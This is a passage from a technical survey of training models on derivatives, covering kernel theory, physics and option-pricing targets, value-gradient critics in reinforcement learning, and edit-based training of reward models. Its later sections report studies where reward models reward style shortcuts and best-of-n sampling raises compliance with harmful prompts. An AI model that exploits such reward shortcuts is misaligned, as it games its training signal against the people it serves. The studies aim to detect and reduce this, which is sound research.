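Brogat-Motte and colleagues calculate how much derivatives help kernel regression, which is easier to analyse than a neural network. Their estimator uses n noisy values and m noisy derivatives, which can be measured at different points from the values. With values alone, their bound on the typical error shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many values. With enough derivative data, the rate can improve to as much as n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes only four times as many. Roughly, this is because the values are then needed only to estimate the few quantities that derivatives can't determine, such as the function's overall level.

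Reaching the fast rate can take many derivatives, since m has to grow like n² even in the theory's most favourable case. With one derivative per value, the bound shrinks as n^(−3/8), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data. Derivatives beyond the threshold do not improve the rate. These are upper bounds and leave out logarithmic factors, so they describe how the guarantee scales, not the error on a given dataset.

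Training on derivatives can also make a model's predictions worse, even when the derivatives are exact and take no extra work to obtain. Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, studied networks whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so only the p output weights train. The test error of such models is known to peak when they have just enough weights to fit the training data exactly, then fall again as they grow. Training on n values puts the peak at p = n, and adding k slope measurements to each value moves it to p = (k + 1)n. For 1,000 samples with one slope each, the peak moves from 1,000 weights to 2,000, so slopes help a model with 1,000 weights and hurt one with 2,000. In the paper's main example, slopes also slightly worsened the value predictions of much larger models.

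Here, as in the polynomial example, the slopes count exactly as extra data points, but the error does not always fall, so derivatives are not guaranteed to help. This result is a poor guide to how deep networks will behave. With frozen hidden weights and many input dimensions, the model can learn only the linear part of the target, and it is given slopes in only a few random directions. Fisher and colleagues point out that these limits prevent it from using most of the information in the gradients. Parts of their derivation are not rigorous, though simulations agree with it closely.

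### Where derivative targets come from

Getting gradients from a teacher network takes one extra backward pass, but they are gradients of a fitted model, with all the faults described in the previous section. If the teacher is the rippled model from that section, a student trained only on values at scattered points will probably smooth out the ripple, but one also trained on the teacher's slopes learns from targets that often point the wrong way. Distilling a large reward model this way would copy its slopes, whether or not they were right.

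In some fields, formulas give exact gradients. The force on each atom in a molecule is the negative derivative of the molecule's energy with respect to the atom's position, so a calculation for 20 atoms can yield one energy and 60 force components. Models of molecular energy routinely train on both.

Simulators can also supply derivatives. Huge and Savine trained networks to price financial options from simulated market paths. A call option with a strike price of 110 pays the amount by which the share ends above 110, so it pays 10 on a path where the share starts at 100 and ends at 120. In their simplest market model, raising the starting price by 1% raises the final price by 1%, so the derivative of this payoff with respect to the starting price is 120/100 = 1.2. On a path that ends at 105, the payoff and its derivative are both zero. Each derivative is noisy, but their average is the true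 slope of the option's price. The method fails for an option that pays a fixed sum if the share ends above 110, because the payoff is a step and its derivative is zero on every path. The robot simulators that Suh and colleagues examined have the same problem. Huge and Savine smooth such payoffs before differentiating them.

According to Huge and Savine, an efficient implementation of automatic differentiation computes thousands of these derivatives in the time it takes to evaluate the price two to five times. In one of their tests, a network trained on about 8,000 samples with derivatives was more accurate than one trained on 64,000 without them. Even if the derivatives add five evaluations per sample, those 8,000 samples take no more computation than 48,000 without derivatives. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model* (Abbas-Turki, Chassagneux and colleagues,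 2026) applies the same approach to training a critic for another option-pricing problem, where it substantially improved the critic's gradients.

When the target function is a black box, its slopes must be estimated by finite differences, which means evaluating the function at x and at x + h and dividing the change by h. Estimating the full gradient this way takes one extra evaluation for each input dimension. Fisher and colleagues repeated their analysis counting each slope the same as a value. For a fixed total of values and slopes, the large models trained on values alone predicted values best. The analysis used slopes in random directions, though, and slopes in well-chosen directions could be more useful.

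Human judges don't supply derivatives. An annotator's preference shows which of two whole responses is better, but not by how much. The closest judges come to providing a finite difference is comparing a response with a lightly edited version of it.

### Noise in the targets

Finite differences magnify noise, and choosing the step size h involves the same trade-off as choosing μ in Saglam and Kalogerias's method. If each measurement of 2a − a² has random error with standard deviation 0.01, the best step size is h ≈ 0.12, and even then the estimated slope is typically off by about 0.17.

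Finite differences also may not add information when the model already trains on both measurements. *Enhancing finite-difference based derivative-free optimization methods with machine learning* (2025) proves that if the model passes exactly through both, the slope term becomes a penalty on curvature. The finite difference is then the model's own average slope between the two points, so the model can match that slope at x only by keeping its curve from bending between them. This penalty can still help by discouraging ripples, but it provides no new evidence about the target. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) notes that the result holds only approximately in its own training, because the network does not fit every point exactly.

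In the theory of Fisher and colleagues, models large enough to fit every noisy value and slope could still predict better than smaller ones if the noise was moderate. Correlation between the errors in a value and its slope made no difference.

### Weighting values against slopes

The weight γ has no natural setting, because slopes have units. In the toy dataset, an answer's quality score rises by 1 per hundred words, or by 0.01 per word. Measuring length in words instead of hundreds of words doesn't change the value errors, but it makes every squared slope error 10,000 times smaller, so the slope term would nearly vanish if γ stayed fixed.

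Random projections can have the same effect. Fisher and colleagues found that when they projected gradients onto a random direction of length 1, as Czarnecki and colleagues recommend, the slope term shrank toward zero as the number of input dimensions d grew, and their models behaved as if they had no derivative data. This happens because the squared projection of a gradient error onto a random unit direction averages only 1/d of the error's squared length. Using a direction of length √d cancels the 1/d factor.

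Even in sensible units, the best γ depends on the noise. Brogat-Motte and colleagues show that a larger γ rules out more of the functions that would fit the values, but also lets more of the derivatives' noise into the result. A loss that includes several orders of derivative has a separate weight for each, as in *Einstein Fields* (2025), which fits networks to the geometry of spacetime. Training can also alternate between the two losses instead of adding them. *Differential learning methods for solving fully nonlinear PDEs* (2022) tried two schedules, one that took a step on each loss in every epoch and one that used a single loss per epoch. Each schedule worked better for a different one of the paper's two training methods, so the schedule, like γ, has to be tuned on held-out data.

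## Does derivative training improve value estimates in control tasks?

Training a critic on derivatives requires target derivatives, and there is no formula or teacher to supply them. In control tasks, an algorithm can calculate them by differentiating the TD target if it has a differentiable model of the environment. Critics trained this way have much more accurate action gradients in small tests, but the gains in reward on simulated robots are uneven.

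### What the policy takes from the critic

The deterministic policy gradient uses the critic only through its gradient with respect to the action. *First-order Sobolev Reinforcement Learning* (Schramm, Perrin-Gilbert and Carpentier, 2025) uses a small control problem that makes this easy to check. The state s and the action a are single numbers, and the next state equals the action. The reward is 0.2a − (a − s)², which favors high positions and penalizes long moves, and the discount γ is 0.9. Schramm and colleagues keep states and actions between −1 and 1, but without those bounds the problem has a simple exact solution.

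Suppose the policy always moves up by a fixed step k, so that π(s) = s + k. Its discounted rewards from state s sum to 2s + 20k − 10k². The derivative with respect to k is 20 − 20k, so the best step is 1.

The deterministic policy gradient, computed from the critic, gives the same answer. For this policy, the slope of the true Q with respect to the action, at the action the policy chooses, is 2 − 2k in every state. The action changes one for one with k. The discount weights sum to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the gradient is 10 × (2 − 2k) = 20 − 20k. Adding 1,000, or any function of the state alone, to Q would change its values but not this gradient.

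D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, use the same fact to limit how wrong a policy update can be. If Q is the true function and Q̂ is the critic, then

error in policy gradient ≤ L/(1 − γ) · average of ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ̂(s, a)‖, at a = π(s),

where L limits how fast the policy's actions change with its parameters. The proof is short. The true and estimated gradients come from the same formula, so their difference is an average of the critic's slope errors, each multiplied by the policy's own derivative. In the small problem L is 1, so a slope error of 0.1 in every state makes the policy gradient wrong by 1. With the more usual discount of 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

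The critic's value error does not appear in this limit.

### Differentiating the TD target

The target for Q(s, a) is y = r(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ = π(s′) is the next action. Changing a changes the reward directly. It also changes the next state, which changes both the value there and the action that the policy takes there. The chain rule gives

∇ₐy = ∇ₐr + γ · (∂s′/∂a) · [∇ₛQ(s′, a′) + (∂a′/∂s′) · ∇ₐQ(s′, a′)].

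The expression in square brackets is the gradient of the next state's value, V(s′) = Q(s′, π(s′)). The target for the state gradient is the same, but with derivatives taken with respect to s instead of a. If a′ is instead the action that maximises Q, Schramm and colleagues treat it as fixed when differentiating. This doesn't change the gradient at a smooth maximum, because ∇ₐQ is zero there.

To check these targets in the small problem, start with a guess that the best achievable value has the form V(s) = 2s + c. The best action then maximises

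0.2a − (a − s)² + 0.9(2a + c) = 2a − (a − s)² + 0.9c,

which gives a = s + 1 and a value of 2s + 1 + 0.9c. This matches the guess if c = 10. So V\*(s) = 2s + 10 and Q\*(s, a) = 2a − (a − s)² + 9.

At s = 0 and a = 0.5, the immediate reward has slope 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so a smaller move would increase it. The next state's value has slope 2, which adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The target slope is +1, so the policy should move further. Differentiating Q\* directly also gives 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.

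### Earlier value-gradient learning

The idea of learning value gradients long predates deep networks. In Werbos's Dual Heuristic Programming, the critic learns the gradient of the value with respect to the state. *Reinforcement Learning by Value-Gradients* (Fairbank, 2008) developed the idea for tasks with a known, deterministic and differentiable model.

Fairbank's main argument is that learning the gradient of the value reduces the need to explore nearby paths. If neither the policy nor the environment is random, training a critic on values along one path provides no information about the paths beside it, so the policy has to try them. The gradient shows directly which neighbouring states are better. It only has to be correct along the path the policy follows, which is usually enough to make that path locally optimal, but it doesn't show whether there is a better path far away.

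Fairbank reported efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude over learning values alone. These experiments used exact models, and many were on a toy problem about moving along a line. Fairbank also proved that one version of the method is equivalent to a policy-gradient algorithm without a value function, and conceded that this "does somewhat discredit the usefulness of using a value-function". With an exact model and a short task, one can instead differentiate the total reward through the whole path. Over long horizons this can produce exploding gradients, which a critic avoids by looking one step ahead.

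### How MAGE trains its critic

D'Oro and Jaśkowski's algorithm, MAGE, learns the model from experience. It repeats these steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment with some added noise, and the algorithm stores what happened.
2. An ensemble of eight neural networks learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. For a stored state, the current policy chooses an action and one of the networks predicts the next state. The algorithm calculates the TD error δ and differentiates it with respect to the action, through the predicted state.
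4. The critic takes a step to reduce ‖∇ₐδ‖ + λ|δ|, with the target held fixed.
5. The policy follows the critic's action gradient.

The limit on the policy's error suggests minimising the gradient term alone. D'Oro and Jaśkowski tried this on a pendulum, using the exact dynamics to rule out errors from a learned model. The critic's action gradient soon fell to about zero for all states and actions, and the policy learned nothing useful. Adding the value term λ|δ| fixed this. They describe the cause as unknown.

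A likely cause is that the gradient term doesn't train how V changes from one state to the next. It only adjusts how Q changes with the action at the policy's choice, but the slope target includes the slope of the next state's value. In the small problem, a critic that gives every state the same value has a slope target of 0.2 − 2(a − s), because the 1.8 from the next state's value is missing. A perfect fit to that target leads to steps of 0.1 instead of 1. On the pendulum, where the torque has little direct effect on the immediate reward, the same mistake would leave a slope close to zero.

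### MAGE's results in 2020

D'Oro and Jaśkowski tested MAGE on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with five random seeds and 100,000 steps of experience. They built MAGE on TD3 and compared it with three baselines: plain TD3, TD3 with ten updates per step, and Dyna-TD3, which uses the same learned model to generate data but trains only on values. MAGE learned at least as fast as all three on every task.

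Another experiment measured the critics' gradients directly. With a fixed, randomly initialised policy on the pendulum, MAGE's critic learned an accurate action gradient, while Dyna-TD3's failed completely. However, the test put Dyna-TD3 at a disadvantage because, as the algorithm is written, both critics train only at the action the current policy would choose. With a fixed policy, that is one action per state, so the values contain no information about how other actions would do. Plain TD3 trains on recorded actions, which include exploration noise, and its gradients may be much better than Dyna-TD3's.

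Several further tests varied MAGE's components:

- **Weight on the value term.** On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, MAGE beat Dyna-TD3 at all four values of λ tested.
- **Quality of the model.** On Pusher, a robot arm task, reducing the ensemble from eight networks to two smaller ones did no harm. A single network with two layers lowered the reward noticeably.
- **Learned reward.** The main experiments gave MAGE the true reward function and its derivatives. Replacing it with a network fitted to observed rewards reduced performance only slightly on Pusher and caused no serious failure on the other tasks.
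- **Longer training.** On HalfCheetah, MAGE reached 9,661 points within 3 million steps, about the same as the 9,637 that TD3 reached within 10 million. The spread between runs was about three times as large for MAGE (2,821 against 859).

On HalfCheetah, derivative training reduced the experience needed but did not improve final performance. Differentiating twice also roughly doubled training time compared with Dyna-TD3.

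The learned-reward result is a little surprising, because a network fitted to reward values can have the wrong slopes. It suggests that these rewards were smooth enough for the network to learn accurate slopes, but it is not evidence that reward networks generally do.

### Taylor TD-learning

Garibbo, Robeyns and Aitchison (2023), in *Taylor TD-learning*, reach a similar update for a different reason. Their aim is to reduce the noise in TD updates. Ordinary TD learning updates the critic at one sampled action at a time, and the updates vary with the action drawn. They instead approximate the average update over a small cloud of actions a + ξ, where ξ is noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each direction. With θ for the critic's parameters, the exact average is

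average over ξ of δ(a + ξ) · ∇θQ(a + ξ).

They replace each factor with its straight-line approximation around a and multiply out. Terms containing ξ once average to zero, and the term containing it twice leaves a factor of σ². The result is

δ · ∇θQ + σ² · (∇θ∇ₐQ) · ∇ₐδ.

The first term is ordinary TD learning. The second moves the critic's action gradient towards the target's action gradient. It is exactly the gradient descent step for ½σ²‖∇ₐδ‖² with the target held fixed, so the method is Sobolev training with σ² as the weight on slopes. Here σ² is the variance of the actions over which the critic should be accurate, whereas the general Sobolev loss offers no natural way to set this weight. The units of σ² also cancel the action units in the squared slope. The same derivation works for a distribution of nearby states.

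The approximation leaves out curvature terms that are also proportional to σ², so it is accurate only where the critic and its target are nearly linear across the cloud. The practical algorithm departs further from the derivation. Garibbo and colleagues found that products of gradients could become very large, so they replaced them with cosine similarities, which depend only on direction. As a result, a tiny slope mismatch affects the critic's update as much as a large one in the same direction.

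Averaging exactly over the noise can never increase the variance of the updates. Garibbo and colleagues found that approximating this average reduced the variance on every task except the pendulum, which has the fewest dimensions. They also proved that the extra term does not make TD learning unstable when the critic is linear in fixed features, the policy is fixed and the time steps are short.

Their most informative experiment compares derivatives with extra samples. A second version of the algorithm drew ten perturbed states and ten perturbed actions at each update, with the same noise variance, and trained only on values. This gave the value-trained critic the variation in actions that Dyna-TD3 lacked. The version with derivatives still did better on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid. The difference was largest on Humanoid, which has by far the most dimensions, and smallest on the pendulum,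 as expected if each direction has to be sampled separately while a derivative covers all of them.

The full algorithm, TaTD3, did as well as or better than four others on six tasks, with five seeds each. MAGE, one of the four, did much worse than TaTD3 on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Both algorithms match action gradients through a learned model, so the details of the loss and its settings matter a lot. TaTD3 also uses state gradients.

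### Accurate gradients with little extra reward

Schramm and colleagues remove one source of error by taking derivatives from a differentiable simulator instead of a learned model. Their critic fits the target y using the Sobolev loss, with separate weights for the state and action derivatives.

They first tested this on the small control problem, with states and actions bounded and both slope weights set to 1. The mean squared errors, averaged over five seeds, were:

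| Critic | Trained on | Value error | Action-gradient error | Policy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, six parameters | Values | 0.0410 | 0.193 | 0.0380 |
| Quadratic, six parameters | Values and slopes | 0.0105 | 0.0316 | 0.0050 |
| Neural network | Values | 0.0445 | 0.433 | 0.0167 |
| Neural network | Values and slopes | 0.0125 | 0.0214 | 0.0014 |

The neural critic's gradient error fell by a factor of 20. Its value error fell by less than a factor of four, and this improvement is less certain because the error varied so much between seeds. The two critics trained only on values had almost the same value error, but the neural critic's gradient error was more than twice the quadratic critic's. A flexible model has more ways to fit the values with the wrong slopes.

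The network trained on values also had a lower policy error than the quadratic, despite having worse gradients. This is possible because the policy in this test picks the action with the highest predicted value rather than following the gradient. The policy errors are therefore weak evidence of how a deterministic policy gradient would do.

The reference solution also has a problem. Schramm and colleagues describe it as the unbounded policy, a = s + 1, clipped to the allowed range. This clipped policy is not optimal in the bounded problem, because there is less to gain from moving up quickly near the upper limit. From s = 0, it jumps to 1 and earns a total of 1.0, while moving to 0.5 and then to 1 earns 1.425. If the reference values came from the clipped policy, the distances in the table are not distances from the true optimum.

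The team then trained SAC on Ant with and without derivative targets, using the same network and settings. The derivative targets made early learning faster and smoother, and predicted values on 1,000 held-out states settled sooner. Overall returns were comparable over five seeds. Schramm and colleagues did not track gradient errors in this experiment, so it is unclear whether the gradients improved as they had in the small problem. They may not have, since exact derivatives can be misleading when feet strike the ground. Or they may have improved without raising overall returns, if gradient error was not what limited the policy.

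### When the environment is random

Randomness in the environment also makes the slope targets noisy. Suppose a bonus is equally likely to be on the left or the right, so the total reward has slope −1 or +1. A single-valued critic should learn a slope of 0, but each sampled target moves it toward −1 or +1. *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) trains a critic to represent both possibilities.

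Their critic is a network Z(s, a, ξ), where ξ is random noise. Each draw of ξ gives one possible total reward, and differentiating that reward with respect to the action gives one possible slope. A second network learns to generate random next states and rewards, and the algorithm differentiates through these samples to produce targets. Training compares the set of predicted reward-and-slope pairs with the set of target pairs, using maximum mean discrepancy (a statistical distance) or a variant of it. The policy still follows only the average, so any benefit must come from learning that average more stably.

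The paper also examines when training on slopes converges. In ordinary TD learning, a backup replaces every estimate with its target and shrinks the difference between any two critics by at least a factor of γ, the discount. This property, called contraction, makes repeated backups converge to a single answer. It isn't guaranteed for slopes, because the chain rule also multiplies them by the sensitivity of the next state to the current one. If each step magnifies a small disturbance by 10%, a discount of 0.9 gives a factor of 0.99, and slope errors shrink slowly. If each step magnifies it by 20%, the factor is 1.08, and slope errors grow.

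Debes and Tuytelaars prove contraction when γκ < 1, where κ depends on how sensitive the environment and the policy are. If the physics makes κ large, the only remedy is a smaller γ, which makes the policy more short-sighted. For the version that learns both state and action gradients, they give

κ = max(1, LₐLπ, Lₛ) + LₛLπ,

where Lₛ and Lₐ limit how fast the next state changes with the state and the action, and Lπ limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state. This κ is never below 1, so a discount of 0.99 allows it to be at most about 1.01. Over a short time step the next state is close to the current one and Lₛ is about 1. The condition then requires Lπ to be below about 0.01, which would make the policy almost indifferent to the state.

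The formula also seems to omit the next state gradient's contribution to the action gradient, which arises because changing the action changes the next state. The paper's derivation of the action gradient includes this term, but the matrix used to calculate κ has a zero in its place. In the small unbounded problem with the policy s + 1, the published formula gives κ = 1, which would mean that every backup shrinks errors by at least 10%. With the term included, the first backup can enlarge the slope errors by up to 27%, and each later one shrinks them by 10%. The errors still vanish, so contraction at every step is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

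Debes and Tuytelaars compared their method with MAGE, TD3 and two distributional critics without derivative training, on six MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds each. Without added noise, their method matched the baselines. They then added noise in two ways, either multiplying each episode's observations by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 or adding Gaussian noise to positions and velocities. Their method led in three of the six tasks under each kind of noise. With scaled observations, MAGE's performance dropped severely on Walker2d and Humanoid.

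A simpler test supports the explanation that random slopes are the problem. A point mass had to find a bonus hidden at one of several locations. As the number of locations increased, the distributional critics trained on slopes did best, while MAGE had no clear advantage over critics trained without slopes.

The comparison with MAGE does not isolate the effect of learning distributions, because the two methods correct for critics' overestimated values in different ways. These corrections were crucial to performance in tests that removed them. The distributional method also takes a lot of compute, because each update needs several samples from the critic and the derivative of each one.

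### What transfers to RLHF

These methods need continuous actions and a differentiable model of the environment. A language model's actions are tokens, which are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount. There are no dynamics to learn, because the next state is the text so far with the new token added, but the derivative of that state with respect to the token, ∂s′/∂a, does not exist. D'Oro and Jaśkowski suggest that continuous approximations could extend their approach to discrete states, but they tested it only on continuous ones.

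The main argument for MAGE does not apply to PPO either. PPO's updates use only the critic's values, so a more accurate action gradient would not improve them. Derivative training would be worth adding only if it made the values more accurate. There is much less evidence for that, and in this section's experiments it consists mainly of results on a one-dimensional problem and steadier value estimates on Ant, where the final returns were about the same.

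## What can stand in for a derivative when the input is text?

Text changes only in whole tokens, so an answer can't move 1% of the way from "Canberra" to "Sydney". Human approval therefore has no derivative with respect to the text.

A reward model has an input gradient because its first layer replaces each token with a vector, called an embedding, and the score varies continuously with these vectors. But a vector between two embeddings is not a token, so annotators can't read it and there is no human judgement for the gradient to match. People can instead judge a finite difference, where the step is an edit to the response.

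### One-token edits and the input gradient

Suppose y′ is the response y with one token replaced, so that the embedding at that position changes from e to e′. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding, then

r(y′) − r(y) ≈ g · (e′ − e).

With two-dimensional embeddings e = (1, 0) and e′ = (0.5, 1), and g = (0.4, −1.2), the predicted change is 0.4 × (−0.5) − 1.2 × 1 = −1.4. One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible substitution at every position.

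The approximation assumes a small step, but the distance between two embeddings is fixed and may be large. If the score's second derivative along the line from e to e′ never exceeds K in magnitude, the error can be as large as ½K‖e′ − e‖². For example, suppose the score is 1 − 2t² at the point a fraction t of the way from e to e′. Its slope at the original token is zero, so the gradient predicts no change, but the score falls by 2.

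The linear estimate can be wrong for edits to several tokens even when it is right for each edit alone. Changing the 4 in "3 + 4 = 7" to a 5 makes the equation false, and so does changing the 7 to an 8. Making both changes gives "3 + 5 = 8", which is true. If each change alone lowers the score by 2, the linear estimate for both is −4, but a good reward model's score would not change. The formula also doesn't cover insertions and deletions, which have no matching pair of embeddings and shift the positions of all later tokens.

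The exact change in score equals the average gradient along the line from e to e′, multiplied by e′ − e. Training on an edit therefore constrains only the average slope between the two tokens, and the slope at either token can still be wrong. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) trains the slope at the example itself. It takes pairs of similar inputs with different labels and adds a loss that aligns the network's input gradient with the vector from one input to the other. A perfectly aligned gradient has zero slope in every direction perpendicular to that vector, which is right only if nothing else about the input matters.

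### Edits that should change the score and edits that should not

If an edit makes a true statement false, the score should fall. The ordinary preference loss works here, with the original as the chosen response:

sensitivity loss = −log σ(r(original) − r(falsified)).

If an edit changes only formatting, padding or tone, the two scores should usually be equal. Writing Δ for the difference between them, a tie has the loss

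invariance loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ = 0.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. A reward model scores "The capital is Canberra" at 2.0, "The capital is Sydney" at 1.5, and the Canberra answer in bold type at 3.0. The sensitivity loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47, and its gradient widens the gap between the correct and incorrect answers' scores. The gradient of the invariance loss, which is 0.81, narrows the gap between the bold and plain versions. Without this training, if the effects of bold type and correctness add, the Sydney answer in bold would score 2.5, more than the correct answer in plain type.

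When the reward gap Δ is small, the invariance loss is about 0.69 + Δ²/8. Replacing Δ with its first-order approximation, g · (e′ − e), turns the loss into a penalty on the slope in the direction of the edit, which is tangent propagation applied to text. The sensitivity loss uses less information than Sobolev training because it specifies only the sign of the change in reward. Both losses are necessary, because a reward model that gives every response the same score minimizes the invariance loss.

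### Invariance without a list of shortcuts

Writing invariance edits seems to require knowing which features are irrelevant. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by moving responses between prompts instead of editing them. Each prompt borrows both the chosen and the rejected response from each of two other prompts. A response written for the prompt is labeled better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses are labeled a tie. This adds 14 comparisons to each original one, eight with a winner and six ties.

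Before any filtering, each chosen response wins five comparisons and loses four, instead of winning the only comparison it appears in. Features that don't depend on the prompt, such as bold type that appears only in chosen responses, therefore become poor predictors of the winner. The method assumes that even a rejected response is better than an irrelevant one. This is doubtful for safety data, where the rejected response may be harmful.

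The team started with 700,000 comparisons and added only those that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about, bringing the total to 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. They then used each reward model to label training data for a DPO policy. In comparisons with GPT-4 that adjust for length, the win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with the new one, which also led to answers that were 29% shorter. With ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, the win rate was 48.3%.

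In a more direct test, Liu, Xiong and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses. The ordinary reward model learned to reward the phrase, and best-of-n sampling selected responses containing it less often with RRM than with the ordinary model. The ties contributed little. Without them, the length-adjusted win rate was 51.7%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was slightly higher (8.44 against 8.31).

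### Adding edits that change quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds sensitivity edits. Its method, CROME, uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to list five attributes that determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and then to rewrite answers so that one attribute gets better or worse while as little else as possible changes. CROME labels the improved version better than the original, and the original better than the degraded version. To train invariance, it places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie.

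*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the effect of irrelevant features and CROME as strengthening the effect of intended ones. CROME's training loss adds the sensitivity and invariance terms with equal weight. (The formula in the June 2025 version subtracts the invariance term, which would reward large gaps between tied answers, but the text describes the sum.)

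The team trained three Gemma-2-9B reward models on the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs for the two benchmarks. reWordBench alters the RewardBench examples with changes such as paraphrases, typos and irrelevant text.

| Training data | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
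| With RRM's additions | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| With CROME's additions | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

CROME slightly reduced accuracy on pairs like the training data, as expected if the ordinary model was using shortcuts that work on UltraFeedback but fail elsewhere. All three models used the same original comparisons, so the results are evidence of better generalisation, but they don't show how many annotator labels the edits could replace.

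In the ablations, adding any of the tested kinds of tie worked better than using sensitivity edits alone. Ties between answers placed under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, and ties made by rewriting the rejected answer until its content matched the chosen one worked best on reWordBench.

CROME also reduced overoptimisation under best-of-n sampling, but did not prevent it. On harmful prompts, the share of selected responses that complied rose from 32.2% at n = 2 to 39.4% at n = 32 with CROME, and from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model.

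A network can satisfy ties between irrelevant answers by detecting that both are off-topic and giving them the same low score, while still rewarding length in relevant answers. The shorter outputs from RRM's policies suggest that the invariance does carry over to relevant answers to some extent, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

### Using edits to reweight the original labels

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to decide how much weight each original comparison should have. Simple rules produce up to four edited versions of the chosen response, or six for code. The rules remove headings and bullets, cut repeated sentences and filler, and replace flattering or overconfident phrases. They shorten the response only if it is much longer than the rejected one. An edit must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, or 85% in mathematics and 75% in code, where it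 must also keep every number.

During training, the current reward model scores the edits. For each comparison, DynaCF calculates

s = average |r(chosen) − r(edited)| + μ · (share of edits that score below the rejected response),

and multiplies the comparison's usual loss by max(0.1, 1 − s). If the chosen response scores 2.0, the rejected one 1.0 and two edits 1.8 and 0.9, the average shift is 0.65. One of the two edits reverses the preference, so with μ = 0.2 the total is s = 0.75 and the comparison gets a quarter of its normal weight. The first 5% of training uses the ordinary loss, because early scores are too unreliable to set the weights.

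The team trained reward models based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the HelpSteer3 dataset. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can see past style. Its hard comparisons set a plainly written better answer against a worse one in a more elaborate style. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Test | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
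| RM-Bench, normal | 74.4 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

Guessing would score 50% on the hard comparisons. The ordinary 4B model scored below that because style misled it, and DynaCF raised it to chance. The 8B model gained less, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so the differences of 0.6 and 0.1 points on the last two tests could be noise.

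Updating the weights during training was important, because calculating them only once beforehand reduced the 4B model's overall RM-Bench accuracy to 66.4%, below that of ordinary training. Scoring the edits throughout training added 12–13% overhead. Liu, Miao and colleagues also tried adding a loss that trained the model to prefer each edited response to the rejected one. This lowered accuracy from 73.1% to between 71.8% and 72.6%, depending on how heavily the extra loss was weighted. They did not test an invariance loss between the chosen response and its edits, so this result doesn't contradict CROME's.

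DynaCF can't separate the effects of length and points in the toy dataset from the first section, because both fit the comparisons equally well however the comparisons are weighted. Reweighting can help only if a dataset contains some comparisons where the two differ.

### What edits reveal about a trained reward model

Edits can also test what an existing reward model responds to. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why the reward model scored one response higher than another. Each explanation names a behaviour, such as answering the question directly. A second language model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the edits raise the lower score and reduce the higher one. The explainer is then trained on these pass-or-fail results.

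If each edit moved the score up or down at random, 25% of explanations would pass. Across three reward models, the pass rate was 19–23% for an earlier method with a fixed list of attributes and 35–38% for GPT-4o. The best of the trained explainers reached only 48%.

The examples also show that an edit's effect depends on the response as well as the behaviour. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", opening a confused answer with a clear "No" raised its score by 2.7, while moving the direct answer to the end of a good response lowered its score by 1.3. For a question about how many legs a MacBook has, adding a clarification to one response raised its score by 5.6, while removing one from the other response lowered its score by only 0.3. The first response claimed that a MacBook has four legs, so the clarification probably also corrected the error, in which case the edit would have changed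 more than intended.

He and colleagues used 50 pairs of responses to identify six suspected biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's own context and giving precise uncertainty ranges. They rewrote rejected responses to add these features and trained the reward model to keep scoring them below the chosen ones. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the biases. The targeted data made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, where it raised the score from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% for ordinary data.

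### Errors from the editor

When a language model writes the edits, a reward model may learn to detect that model's style instead of the intended difference. CROME partly guards against this by labelling Gemini's rewrites as preferred when they improve an answer and rejected when they degrade it. In RewardExplainer's debiasing data, GPT-4o's rewrite is always the rejected response, so the reward model could lower its loss by penalising GPT-4o's style.

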